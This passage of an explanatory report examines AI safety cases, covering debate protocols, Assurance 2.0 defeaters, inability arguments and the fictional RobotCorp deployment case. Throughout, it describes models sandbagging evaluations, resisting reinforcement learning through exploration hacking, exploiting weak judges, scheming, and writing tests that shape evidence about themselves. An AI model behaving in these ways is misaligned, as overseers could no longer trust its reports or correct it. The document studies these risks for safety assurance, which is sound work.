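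*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One system writes the change, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a single step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's machines run a different version. A person can then settle the debate by looking up the version number.

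In the sketch, the judge is itself a model, which imitates the decisions of human judges.

### The four claims and how they combine

The sketch's four main claims follow the same layout as the monitor argument. Here ε′ is the agent's permitted error rate at the end of training, and ε is the somewhat higher rate permitted during deployment.

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
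| 1 | (1) | Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium, so the agent is good at debate. | Claim 1 |
| 2 | (2) | If it has, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. | Claim 2 |
| 3 | (3) | If the agent is wrong in at most ε′ of cases after training, it is wrong in at most ε during deployment. | Claim 3 |
| 4 | (4) | If the agent is wrong in at most ε of cases during deployment, it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. | Claim 4 |
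| 1, 2 | (5) | After training, the agent is wrong in at most ε′ of cases. | 1, 2, modus ponens |
| 1, 2, 3 | (6) | During deployment, it is wrong in at most ε of cases. | 3, 5, modus ponens |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (7) | The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. | 4, 6, modus ponens |

Line 4 is this case's version of "if the monitor is honest, deployment is safe". In the sketch, honesty is meant to follow from facts about training rather than being assumed, as it was in the monitor argument. Lines 2 to 4 are conditionals, so if training never reached an equilibrium, they could all be true without supporting line 7.

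The researchers treat each claim as either true or false, but note that a real case should use probabilities. If each claim were 90 percent likely, the argument would guarantee only a 60 percent probability for line 7, because the claims' chances of being false add up.

### Claim 1: the agent has become good at debate

A global equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each debater, such that neither debater could increase its reward by changing only its own policy. Training may instead settle in a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a large one would. The developer therefore has to show that debaters with realistic computing power can play a global equilibrium, that training has settled, and that it has settled close to a global equilibrium.

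A proof could establish the first of these, and a flattened reward curve supports the second. For the third, the researchers offer only what they call weak evidence: algorithms can quickly solve games of this type when the games are small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debates in ordinary language are too large for that.

The institute's researchers worry most about exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens a rewarded behaviour only if the model tries it. A debater that never used a certain good counterargument, perhaps because it didn't want people to learn of it, would never be rewarded for it. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't missing much reward by avoiding strategies it could have tried. Nobody yet knows how to obtain this evidence. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed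 that researchers can make language models that resist reinforcement learning in this way, and that simple forms of the behaviour are detectable.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests. In one, the developer freezes the first debater and keeps training the second against it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing close to its best. But the second debater is usually a copy of the same model and might avoid the same strategies, in which case the test would show nothing.

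The researchers call their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch". Training might also get stuck in a poor local equilibrium without the model deliberately causing it, or the model might manipulate how training changes it. The researchers rule out this manipulation by assuming that the model is not extremely superhuman.

### Claims 3 and 4: what happens in deployment

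A model that debated honestly in training might behave differently once deployed, either because the work is different or because it was only pretending to be honest. In the sketch, debates therefore continue on every answer and action during deployment, and the developer retrains the model at regular intervals with the same reward as before. Claim 3 assumes that this retraining is frequent enough, reaches every copy of the model and still rewards the truth.

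Retraining corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it, so the argument works only where a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues put a bound on the total loss, which grows no faster than

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

Here $\rho$ is the most harm one decision can do, $k$ is the number of decisions between retrainings and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The first term is the harm from correcting the agent late, and its average per decision shrinks as $T$ grows. The second term covers errors that remain even after training. Its average per decision never shrinks, so more retraining with the same flawed reward does not remove it.

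For claim 4, the researchers assume that every error is the worst thing the agent could have done at that moment, and ask how many such errors it would take to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose sabotage takes 30 errors, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and gets 1 percent of them wrong, an average of 10 errors. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million reaches 30. But an agent that chooses when to err could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others, with the same average. The claim therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which an average error rate does not provide.

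As an extra check, another version of the model debates the final paper's accuracy several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate adds little protection if the model misses the same flaw each time, just as Ariane 5's backup unit failed along with the active one.

Other assumptions under claim 4 are that:

- the agent cannot interfere with the reset or coordinate across runs;
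- staff follow the procedure;
- further training doesn't give the agent abilities that make sabotage easier;
- the agent cannot do slow damage through statements that are true but misleading.

The sketch works through only one threat, sabotage through research papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to be covered by similar arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for taking their name from safety engineering but not its practice of analysing hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch's checks do continue into deployment, but it covers hazards in far less detail than training.

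Some supporters of debate go further and argue that a truthful model solves the whole problem, because people can ask it what the right thing to do is. Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, rejects this argument in a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Buhl and colleagues don't rely on the argument. They exclude questions of value from the agent's work and list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

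### Claim 2: why winning should require the truth

To support claim 2, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M, because people who could simply check the agent's answers would not need debate. In M, a judge answers a question at the end of every possible line of argument and counterargument, which makes M far too large to run in practice. With five steps and ten subclaims at each step, the judge would have to answer 100,000 questions.

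A real debate follows one path through this tree and ends with one question. If the debaters are good, they foresee how the other paths would go, so the result gives information about the whole tree. The researchers compare this to a game of Go, which shows who is the better player even though it contains a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

Claim 2 therefore has two parts. The debate must give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers must mostly be true, even after slight disturbances. A theorem can help with the first part, but the second depends on facts about people and the world.

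The earliest theorems about debate assume perfect players with unlimited computing power. With such players, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle a very large class of questions, including ones whose full proofs would be exponentially long. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win. Their protocols let the honest debater win in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, so they lose the advantage of following a single path through it.

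### Obfuscated arguments

When researchers tried single-path debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) and called such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

The standard example concerns prime numbers. Let $x$ be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that $x$ is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. Her opponent, Bob, has to say which, and he can only guess. If he guesses right, Alice divides that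 range into ten more, and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing right five times in a row is one in 100,000.

This would not mislead M, because M checks every range. Debate would therefore give a different answer from M, and line 2 would be false because a debater could play very well and still be dishonest.

### The prover-estimator protocol

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the mistake.

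1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and Alice breaks it down in turn. If Bob's new probabilities conflict with his old one in the direction she predicted, she gains. If they conflict in the other direction, she loses.
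5. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was.

In the prime number example, Bob can give each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she picks a range at random and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and once in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is

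$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also gives zero. Obfuscation no longer pays.

If Alice is honest and Bob lies about her main claim, he must either keep lying until the judge contradicts him or switch to the truth and contradict himself. The rewards grow each round, so Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds and wins the debate.

This can fail if her argument is fragile. Suppose $x$ is prime, and Alice honestly says that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can insist that exactly one range contains a factor, while giving each range a 90 percent chance of containing none. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so Alice gains very little by pointing to any of them.

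The protocol therefore adds an assumption, stability. An argument is stable with factor $\rho$ (a different quantity from the $\rho$ in the loss bound) if errors of at most $\delta$ in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\delta$. For the ten ranges, $\rho$ is 10. For a conclusion that follows from any three of five pieces of evidence, it is 5/3, because the conclusion fails only if three pieces fail together. The number of debates needed to distinguish honest from dishonest play in training grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, $\rho^d$ is 100,000 for the first argument and about 13 for the second.

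Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a debater can make a fragile argument stable by collecting enough independent evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. If five studies are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99 percent of the time. If the studies rely on the same data and their errors always coincide, the majority is right only 90 percent of the time. The protocol doesn't check independence, so someone has to establish it another way.

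### What the theorem proves

The first half of the theorem guarantees a minimum reward, against any Bob, however powerful, to an honest Alice who knows the answers to her own subclaims and argues stably. In the second half, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers who limits her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. This half holds even if Alice argues unstably or doesn't know the answers to her subclaims. If she does know them and argues stably on nearly all questions, her error rate at equilibrium is at most a small multiple of a tolerance set in the theorem, which is the kind of result line 2 requires.

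The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrects. A safety case that cited the first version would have relied on a faulty theorem. Machine-checking proofs reduces this risk. In a Lean community (2023) thread, Irving describes formalising an earlier, fairly simple theorem about debate in Lean.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a plain account of the protocol. In reply, Beth Barnes, who had helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. In her view, it was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile, and the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that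 they have not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. This gap limits what the agent can do more than it threatens safety, but a company that got no answer to most of its questions would be tempted to use a less careful method.

### From the idealised game to a trained model

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him. The proof builds him step by step using the true answers, which nobody has. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims $q$, by a factor of at least $2^{2q}$, or about a million for ten subclaims. And Bob must be able to use everything that Alice can compute. In the comments on his post, Irving says that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

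Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to use the protocol to train small language models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used more capable models in place of the human judge. With the smallest model, they trained the estimator after each batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, for up to 100 batches. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, even though it received the correct answers for its subclaims. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. The larger models did no better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50 percent.

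Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training adjusts a model, and argue that the small scale does not fully explain the result. Their results can't settle whether they are right. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests it never learned to play the game rather than that it reached a bad equilibrium, and models this small may be unable to break down a claim sensibly whatever the reward. Guan and Hou do not think the result refutes the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The study is a warning about claim 1, because rewards modelled on the theorem did not produce good debaters.

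*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises other attempts to train with debate that have gone better. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training reduced reward hacking (earning reward in ways that developers did not intend) compared with a standard method that uses feedback from an AI model. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics by training with a weaker model as the judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. This is a problem for the safety case, because a debater that wins by exploiting the judge may satisfy claim 1 while making claim 2 false.

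### Whether M would find the truth

Even if debate matched M exactly, M might be wrong. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument behind them, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to try next. Worse, there may be convincing step-by-step arguments for some falsehoods. A debater could change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the final question would not notice. Some older protocols catch this by cross-examining the debaters, but prover-estimator debate does not.

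M also depends on its judges. Their systematic mistakes don't average out over training as random ones do, and Irving identifies them as a weak point of debate. The researchers propose measuring these mistakes in trial debates on questions with known answers, although people might judge other questions less well. The developer must also show that the model imitating the judges does so faithfully. The researchers would support this with evidence that the model lacks the ability to deceive, but they are unsure whether that would work for a capable model.

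Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

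| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, a single model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate moved people towards the truth, and a single persuasive model did not. But more than four in ten judgements were still wrong after the debate, compared with half for guessing, and claim 2 needs systematic errors to be small. The debaters had no special training and did not narrow their dispute to one small question, so the sketch's method might do better. Results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. These models gave their own judgements instead of imitating people, so the experiment doesn't directly test the sketch's simulated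 judge.

How well debate works also depends on the gap in skill between the debaters and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill, but the success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. Evidence about today's judges and debaters may therefore not apply to the more capable agent in the sketch.

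Finally, training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so the sketch needs M's answers to remain true after small disturbances. This is stability again, but here it is an assumption about research questions in general. Buhl and colleagues leave the box for its evidence blank.

| Claim | Main assumptions | What would discharge it | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is good at debate | Training finds a global equilibrium; the model doesn't avoid rewarding strategies | An exploration guarantee, and training runs that reliably produce good debaters | Guan and Hou's small models did not learn; Jang and colleagues showed that models can resist training | Open |
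| 2. Good play means mostly correct answers | Arguments are stable; the debaters are similar in ability; judges make few systematic errors | A proof that debate matches M, and trials of judges on questions with known answers | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem; 57.6 percent accuracy for people in Carro and colleagues' tests | First part proved for an idealised game, under conditions; open for trained models |
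| 3. Honesty does not drop much in deployment | Retraining is frequent, reaches every copy and still rewards the truth | Checks of the retraining process, and error rates measured in use | A design and a theoretical argument from Buhl and colleagues | Open |
| 4. The deployment tolerates some errors | Sabotage takes many bad actions; errors don't cluster; runs can't coordinate | Threat modelling, measured error rates and outside checks that staff follow the procedure | An outline for one threat from Buhl and colleagues | Open |

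## Assurance 2.0: safety cases that record their open doubts

The debate sketch marks its missing evidence in its own way, with blank boxes and lists of open problems. Assurance 2.0 sets rules for where a safety case records such gaps and how they affect its conclusion. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed the method for conventional systems, such as flight controls and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Since 2025, researchers have also tried it on frontier AI.

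### Steps that must be deductive

An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree, with the top claim above its subclaims and the evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require every step up the tree to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Most steps need a side-claim to meet this requirement, which states the condition under which the step works.

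Take the claim that the monitor sees every harmful action. An engineer might divide it into subclaims: the monitor sees every command the AI system runs, every file it changes and every message it sends. These do not entail the parent claim, since the system might act in some other way. The side-claim $W$ rules this out by stating that the system can act only through commands, files and messages. With $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ for the subclaims and $C$ for the parent, the step is

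$$(W \land S_1 \land S_2 \land S_3) \rightarrow C.$$

A reviewer who suspects that the system has another channel now knows exactly which statement to attack.

The side-claim has to be specific to be useful. An engineer could make any step deductive by adding "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent". But that only restates the step, as the `link` axiom did in the Lean example, and gives a reviewer nothing to check.

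Evidence enters the tree in two stages, first as a claim about what was measured and then as a claim about what people want to know, because the two are rarely the same. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count left out planes that did not return, it showed where a plane could take damage and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the places without holes rather than the fuselage. For an AI model, the step from the measured claim, "it failed every hacking test", to the useful claim, "it cannot hack", needs its own justification.

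### What a doubt does to the argument

Anyone who doubts a claim, a step or a piece of evidence can attach a defeater to it. The defeater's effect depends on what an investigation finds.

| State of the defeater | Effect on the claim it challenges |
|---|---|
| Nobody has settled it | The claim is unsupported until somebody does |
| Confirmed | The claim is unsupported, and the developer must change the argument or the system |
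| Refuted | None, though the defeater can stay in the case as a record |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | None, provided that the developer shows the risk is small |

One unsettled defeater at the bottom of the tree leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim. Concluding that the top claim is therefore false would be denying the antecedent. A confirmed defeater makes the claim it challenges false only if it states the exact negation of that claim, and even then the claims further up become only unsupported.

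Some doubts remain however hard people work on them. A sensor might fail in a way nobody has seen, or a human reviewer might miss an error. A developer can accept such a doubt if its likelihood and worst consequences together fall below a set threshold. Small doubts also add up, so the developer has to count them. Ten minor warnings from a tool that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred are not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, insist that people accept these risks consciously and record the decision in the case.

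The test for accepting the top claim is indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge. Developers must have considered and countered doubts so thoroughly that they are "confident none remain that could change the decision". This standard is demanding, but it relies on the developers' judgement of their own search. The partners who left Ariane 5's horizontal bias unprotected might well have said they met it. The method therefore depends heavily on who looks for defeaters and how much they want to find them.

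### The view that safety arguments are inductive

Many practitioners would reject the demand for deductive steps. *CoDefeater* (2024), which studies whether language models can find defeaters, describes the usual approach as inductive, meaning that subclaims support their parent claim but do not make it certain. On this view, a thousand successful tests are a good reason to trust a system, but the argument from them is not deductive.

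Bloomfield and Rushby reply that if the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their own manifesto for the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), still allows such inductive steps "if absolutely necessary".

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because deductive steps only move an argument's uncertainty into the evidence and the side-claims. If a step divides safety into one subclaim per hazard, its side-claim is that the developers have found every hazard. They can support this only inductively, by showing that competent people used a good method and searched diligently. The deductive step still helps, because it puts the uncertainty in an explicit claim that a reviewer can challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves later observed that most of the remaining doubt often lies in the side-claims.

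### An inability argument and the antecedent it needs

An inability argument concludes that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the necessary skill. Such an argument needs no safeguards and makes no assumptions about the model's goals, so it suits models that are still fairly weak. Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives one for hacking. Developers identify how a model could help attackers, choose proxy tasks that require the same skills, and test the model on them. At its core is a short argument:

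1. The model failed the proxy tasks.
2. If the model had the skills that attackers need, it would have passed.
3. So the model lacks those skills. (From 1 and 2, by modus tollens)

The tests establish line 1. Line 2 holds only if the tests drew out the model's full ability, which testers call full elicitation. Elicitation can fail because of a poor prompt or a missing tool. It also fails if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in which case the test results look the same as those of a model without the skills.

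More tests of the same kind do not solve this. To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, among other measures, one that the mathematician I. J. Good took from wartime codebreaking. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the skills would have a 20 percent chance of hiding them on every test. Then

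$$\frac{P(\text{fails every test, given that it lacks the skills})}{P(\text{fails every test, given that it has them})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{0.2} = 5.$$

An evaluator who began with even odds that the model lacks the skills could never become more than 83 percent confident of it, however many tests the model failed.

Evidence on detecting sandbagging is mixed. In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in which a red team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

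This helps an inability argument more than it seems to, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored badly before. But somebody has to supply a correct demonstration, which is hard for attacks that no person knows how to carry out. A model might also resist the training itself, as the models in Jang and colleagues' work on exploration hacking did. In both experiments, people had made the models misbehave, and a model that came to hide its abilities on its own might do it differently.

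### Putting numbers on the doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the hacking template. To estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. They answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if their estimates agreed closely.

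| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
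| The model schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19% |

If these defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them held would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of them, so this figure describes an unfinished template.

The estimates deserve little weight, although on 100 forecasting questions with known answers the procedure was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. When the researchers repeated it ten times for each defeater, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model will tend to share its mistakes. Seven of the eight estimates fall within 11 points of each other, although the defeaters have little in common. The estimate for scheming comes from a model whose training data ended in October 2023, before most experiments on scheming.

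The researchers then worked out how doubt builds up through an argument. Nobody can write a test for an unimagined attack, so the template proposes watching for new kinds of attack after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this into a hypothetical plan to take the model offline within seven days of a new attack, and assigned a confidence level to each stage.

| Stage | Confidence, given the evidence |
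|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 60% |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 80% |

Each stage also needs a side-claim about its evidence, and the plan needs one more side-claim that the stages follow each other without delay, for a total of seven uncertain components. Multiplying their probabilities gives 20 percent confidence in the plan, while adding up the doubts, as in the monitor example, gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. To reach 95 percent by either method, each component would need to be about 99.3 percent certain.

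The last stage shows why this is hard. A successful rehearsal supports that stage only if the rehearsal resembles a real emergency. A company that stood to lose revenue might not follow its own protocol, and no rehearsal can show what its executives would do.

Critics of numerical confidence estimates have good grounds. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all could give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

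Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that the old methods ignored why an argument has several subclaims. Testing and automatic code analysis, for instance, might both address the same worry. If each settles it with 90 percent confidence and their mistakes are independent, the two together give 99 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives only 81 percent, which penalises the developer for doing extra work. The new method uses different formulas for different kinds of step and keeps the old calculation for some.

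The change would probably not rescue the seven-day plan, because every one of its stages has to succeed. A second way of detecting attacks, such as shared reports from companies' security teams, would help more than a better formula. It would also leave a puzzle that Barrett and colleagues identify. If the developer accepts some doubt about the monitoring as residual, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the risk, which here is the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

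### RobotCorp: a case that is open about being unfinished

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a deployment decision at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code and merge it into the company's codebase.

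The team hoped to build on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their developer did not intend). The case was a poor fit because it covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. It also addressed only severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above a billion dollars, while RobotCorp's limit was ten million. In the car industry's terms, RobotCorp had bought a component without usable assumptions of use. The team recommends that AI developers supply these assumptions, as makers of car and railway components do.

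RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty, or a loss above ten million dollars. The draft splits the permitted risk among the possible causes of harm.

| Cause | Permitted probability | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
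| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | In the draft |

The draft gives three arguments that the agent won't cause harm by scheming through product code: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, checks catch harmful code before it merges, and physical limits on the robots prevent injury even if bad code gets through. The team expects to drop the first argument, which it took from Google DeepMind's case.

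The draft supports a decision about whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence, which is a smaller decision than whether the agent is safe to deploy. For an earlier version, the team showed that the top claim would follow if the assumptions and side-claims were true, the evidence was satisfactory and the defeaters were dealt with. This discharged the assumptions only in the logician's sense, by making them conditions of the result without showing that they were true. The team does not expect the current version to be valid yet.

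A great deal remains open:

- The evidence for the code checks does not exist yet. The draft marks it "to be gathered", including how many planted acts of sabotage the checks catch and whether different tools miss the same ones.
- Of the 18 defeaters in the team's table, 17 are unresolved. Eleven of these concern the agent's supposed inability to scheme, and would go if the team dropped that ground.
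- The agent might act faster than people can respond, and the properties that make the code checks effective might fail together.
- One check looks for sabotage that an agent has spread over several harmless-looking changes. It has no standard precedent, so nobody knows how well it should perform.
- Working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways that nobody can foresee. The team rates this doubt as serious and thinks that more evidence cannot settle it.
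- Nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000.

The draft's arithmetic also leaves out harm that the agent does directly to the company's own systems. The draft assigns the entire risk limit of 1 in 40,000 to scheming through product code, so any risk of direct harm takes the total over the limit.

The agent can also affect the evidence about itself. If it writes tests for its own code, those tests become part of the case for trusting it. The draft says that such material should not count as evidence until someone independently re-establishes it, and that the agent must have no access to the safety case. Only a company policy currently prevents this access, so a breach might go unnoticed.

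A new version of the model, a change to the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools), or a change to the agent's permissions triggers revalidation. Until revalidation succeeds, the agent can propose code but not merge it. If staff confirm that the agent has schemed, they suspend it and withdraw everything it has contributed since the last verified version.

These triggers are clear and easy to check, but they cover only changes to the agent. If reviewers grew careless after two quiet months, no trigger would fire. The agent's code would also remain in robots that customers already own after the three-month window ends, although the draft counts harm over those products' whole lifetimes.

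### Conditions that change by themselves

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think that safety claims about AI are conditional by nature. Developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and may find more after release. Evaluators often have no correct answers to compare a system with, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been certified. A company that builds on another company's model may not control when the model changes. Any safety claim therefore holds for one version and one use, given what testers have found so far.

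The seL4 proof is also conditional, but the kernel's code stays the same until somebody edits it. When an application runs on a supplier's model, a change to that model can make an assumption in the application's safety case false without the owner changing anything. The owner then needs a record of which doubts to reopen.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this record. It draws on 46 papers to identify 16 things that a defeater's documentation should include, such as who raised it, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains and what should prompt a review. The form groups these under six questions. A card for sandbagging in the hacking template might read as follows.

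| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The model may have failed the proxy tasks on purpose. A red team raised this after scores rose with further training. |
| Who? | Two evaluators with experience of fine-tuning; no outside reviewer yet |
| When? | Before release, on version 3 of the model |
| Where? | The step from "failed the tasks" to "lacks the skills" |
| Why? | If true, the inability argument gives no support to the top claim. |
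| How? | Train on correct demonstrations and test again. Reopen for every new version. Remaining risk: tasks for which nobody can write a demonstration. |

A card like this would have helped anyone reusing Ariane 4's software, because the "where" and "when" entries would have tied the unprotected variable to that rocket's trajectory. However, a card can only record a doubt that someone has raised. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

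### The critique from the assurance tradition

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise AI developers for building a model first and then arguing that it is safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. The paper warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision someone has already made.

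They also criticize the hacking template, which cites evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template into the seven-day plan. Writing out the argument exposed its weakness, which supports the critics' point that the argument matters.

It is less clear how much a fuller development history would help with sandbagging. Developers could check the records to see whether training ever rewarded a model for low scores, and change the training if it did. But nobody chooses the billions of numbers inside a model the way engineers choose the shape of a turbine blade, and a careful development process is weaker evidence when developers cannot predict what it will produce.

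Outside reviewers are a more direct remedy for paper safety. Barrett and colleagues compare a developer to a defence lawyer, who may argue one side as long as somebody competent argues the other. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

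### Whether developers can reach high assurance

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very capable systems arrive soon. Some arithmetic shows the size of the task. Suppose that a developer puts the chance that its model is scheming at 3 percent and wants to bring it down to 0.25 percent. In odds, that means going from 3 to 97 down to 0.25 to 99.75, so the new evidence needs a likelihood ratio of

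$$\frac{3/97}{0.25/99.75} \approx 12.3.$$

An honest model would have to be about 12 times as likely as a scheming one to produce the evidence. Ordinary behavioural tests fall well short of that if schemers can recognise them. If half of all scheming models would behave perfectly throughout the tests, an honest model is at most twice as likely as a scheming one to produce a perfect result, which lowers the probability of scheming only from 3 percent to about 1.5 percent.

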